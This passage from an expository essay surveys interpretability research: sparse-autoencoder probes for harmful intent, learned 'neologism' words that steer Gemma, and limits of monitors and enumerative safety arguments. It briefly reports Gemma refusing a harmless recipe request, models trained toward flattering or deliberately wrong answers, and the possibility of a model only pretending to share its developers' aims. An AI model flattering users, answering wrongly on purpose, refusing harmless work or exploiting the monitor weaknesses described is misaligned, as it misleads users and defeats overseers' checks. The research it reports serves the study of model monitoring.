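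Practical tests in 2025 were also disappointing. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes for 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page or whether an athlete played basketball. For each question, they chose the best of several probing methods on one set of examples and scored it on another. They then repeated the process with probes built on autoencoder features among the options. With plenty of data, an autoencoder probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 questions, and the average final score fell slightly. The autoencoder probes didn't help when examples were scarce or unbalanced, and they often did worse when the test data changed, for example into another language. A related post, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, describes how promising results kept disappearing once the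 researchers found a strong enough baseline.

Smith and colleagues got similar results when detecting harmful intent. A single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. About 20 features together could, but they did clearly worse than a linear probe on new datasets and jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap with the probe. The team gave this research lower priority, though it still found autoencoders useful for spotting accidental cues in its data, such as requests in one collection that ended in brackets.

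Marks doesn't think such tests measure what autoencoders are for. In his view, even an autoencoder that perfectly divided a network's activations into understandable features might not produce better classifiers. The commenter who proposed "schmarmful intent" added that the tests look inside the model only for concepts people already have, so they may favour a probe trained on human labels. The commenter suggested testing whether the features predict the model's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that detecting harmful intent matters in practice, and that such a large gap suggests the autoencoder missed something. The 2025 results are good evidence that autoencoders are poor monitors for properties people can already label, but weaker evidence that they fail to find the network's own categories.

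### New words for model concepts

If a network's categories differ from human ones, human names for them may mislead. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, give the example of a neuron that OpenAI called a "sentiment neuron" in 2017 because its activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. They would relabel it sentiment with a small M, for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out.

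They also propose teaching such words to the model. A researcher adds a word to the vocabulary and trains only its vector until prompts that contain the word lead to the preferred answer in each pair of examples. To capture Gemma's standard for a good answer, Hewitt and colleagues had it score several of its own answers to each question and paired the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" the new word, Gemma refused on safety grounds. Refusals were often the answers it scored lowest, which few people would guess from the phrase "not good". The effect on its scores was modest, averaging 3.8 out of 5 for "extremely" good answers and 3.2 for "extremely not" good ones.

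Hewitt and colleagues argue that new words are useful even if ordinary language can describe any concept at sufficient length, because people can't easily reuse or combine long descriptions. A short word like "house" also gives them "houseboat" and "courthouse". Others expect the need for new words to disappear as larger models come to share human concepts, but Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen once systems outperform people. Their example is the surprising 37th move that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, for which people still lack a general concept.

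Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method on seven simple behaviours, including short, flattering and deliberately wrong answers, in a small Gemma model. They scored each new word by

gap closed = (score with the word − default score) / (score of the training examples − default score)

The new words closed 92% of the gap on average. Replacing each word in the prompt with the model's own description of its meaning closed 83%. Single-word synonyms did much worse.

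The model suggested "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant "answer in one sentence", which was odd. A request for "a lack answer" cut its replies from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, or 65% of the way to the 1.2 sentences of the training examples. The same request also shortened the replies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. An ordinary English word can evidently affect models in ways no reader would expect. This is also a reason to be cautious about autoencoder features that a language model has described in plain English.

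New words change where researchers look, but the search is still limited to what they choose to look for. People chose all seven behaviours, and the examples that define a word determine what it can mean. A new word also changes a model's input and output without showing which layers are responsible. If a network's intermediate stage has no human counterpart, someone has to find it and collect examples of it before defining a word for it, as researchers did when they used chess positions to teach grandmasters AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts.

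### Familiar stages and claims of safety

Finding lanes, vehicles and a planned path inside a driving network is not enough to show that it is safe, because safety also depends on whatever else affects the steering. Even if these familiar stages reproduced 99.9% of the network's decisions, at ten decisions a second they would miss 36 an hour. The 99.9% figure also doesn't show when these misses happen, and a high average is little reassurance if they are concentrated in rare situations, such as a ball rolling out between parked cars. A network can also use a familiar representation for the wrong purpose, as GTRS did when a car-ahead feature affected its traffic-light score.

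Some researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would support a much stronger argument. Marks calls the plan "enumerative safety" and says it depends on an exhaustive and highly accurate account of what a model computes, which would let an inspector check every item for danger. The autoencoders that missed most of the known features in artificial data fall far short of providing such an account, and Smith and colleagues doubt that a network has one true set of concepts to list. They argue that an approximate account may still be good enough to help detect a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims.

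A claim about a specific monitor is easier to defend. A developer can measure the harmful-intent probe's error rate on jailbreaks outside its training data, and can rely on the probe without claiming to understand the rest of the network. Its weakness is that it depends on the labels. Marks gives the example of a model that might report either what it believes is correct or what it thinks the human believes. If the human is right in every labelled example, both give the same answers, and a probe called "truth" could have learned either. Examples in which the human is wrong would distinguish the two, but only for questions where someone else can supply the right answer.
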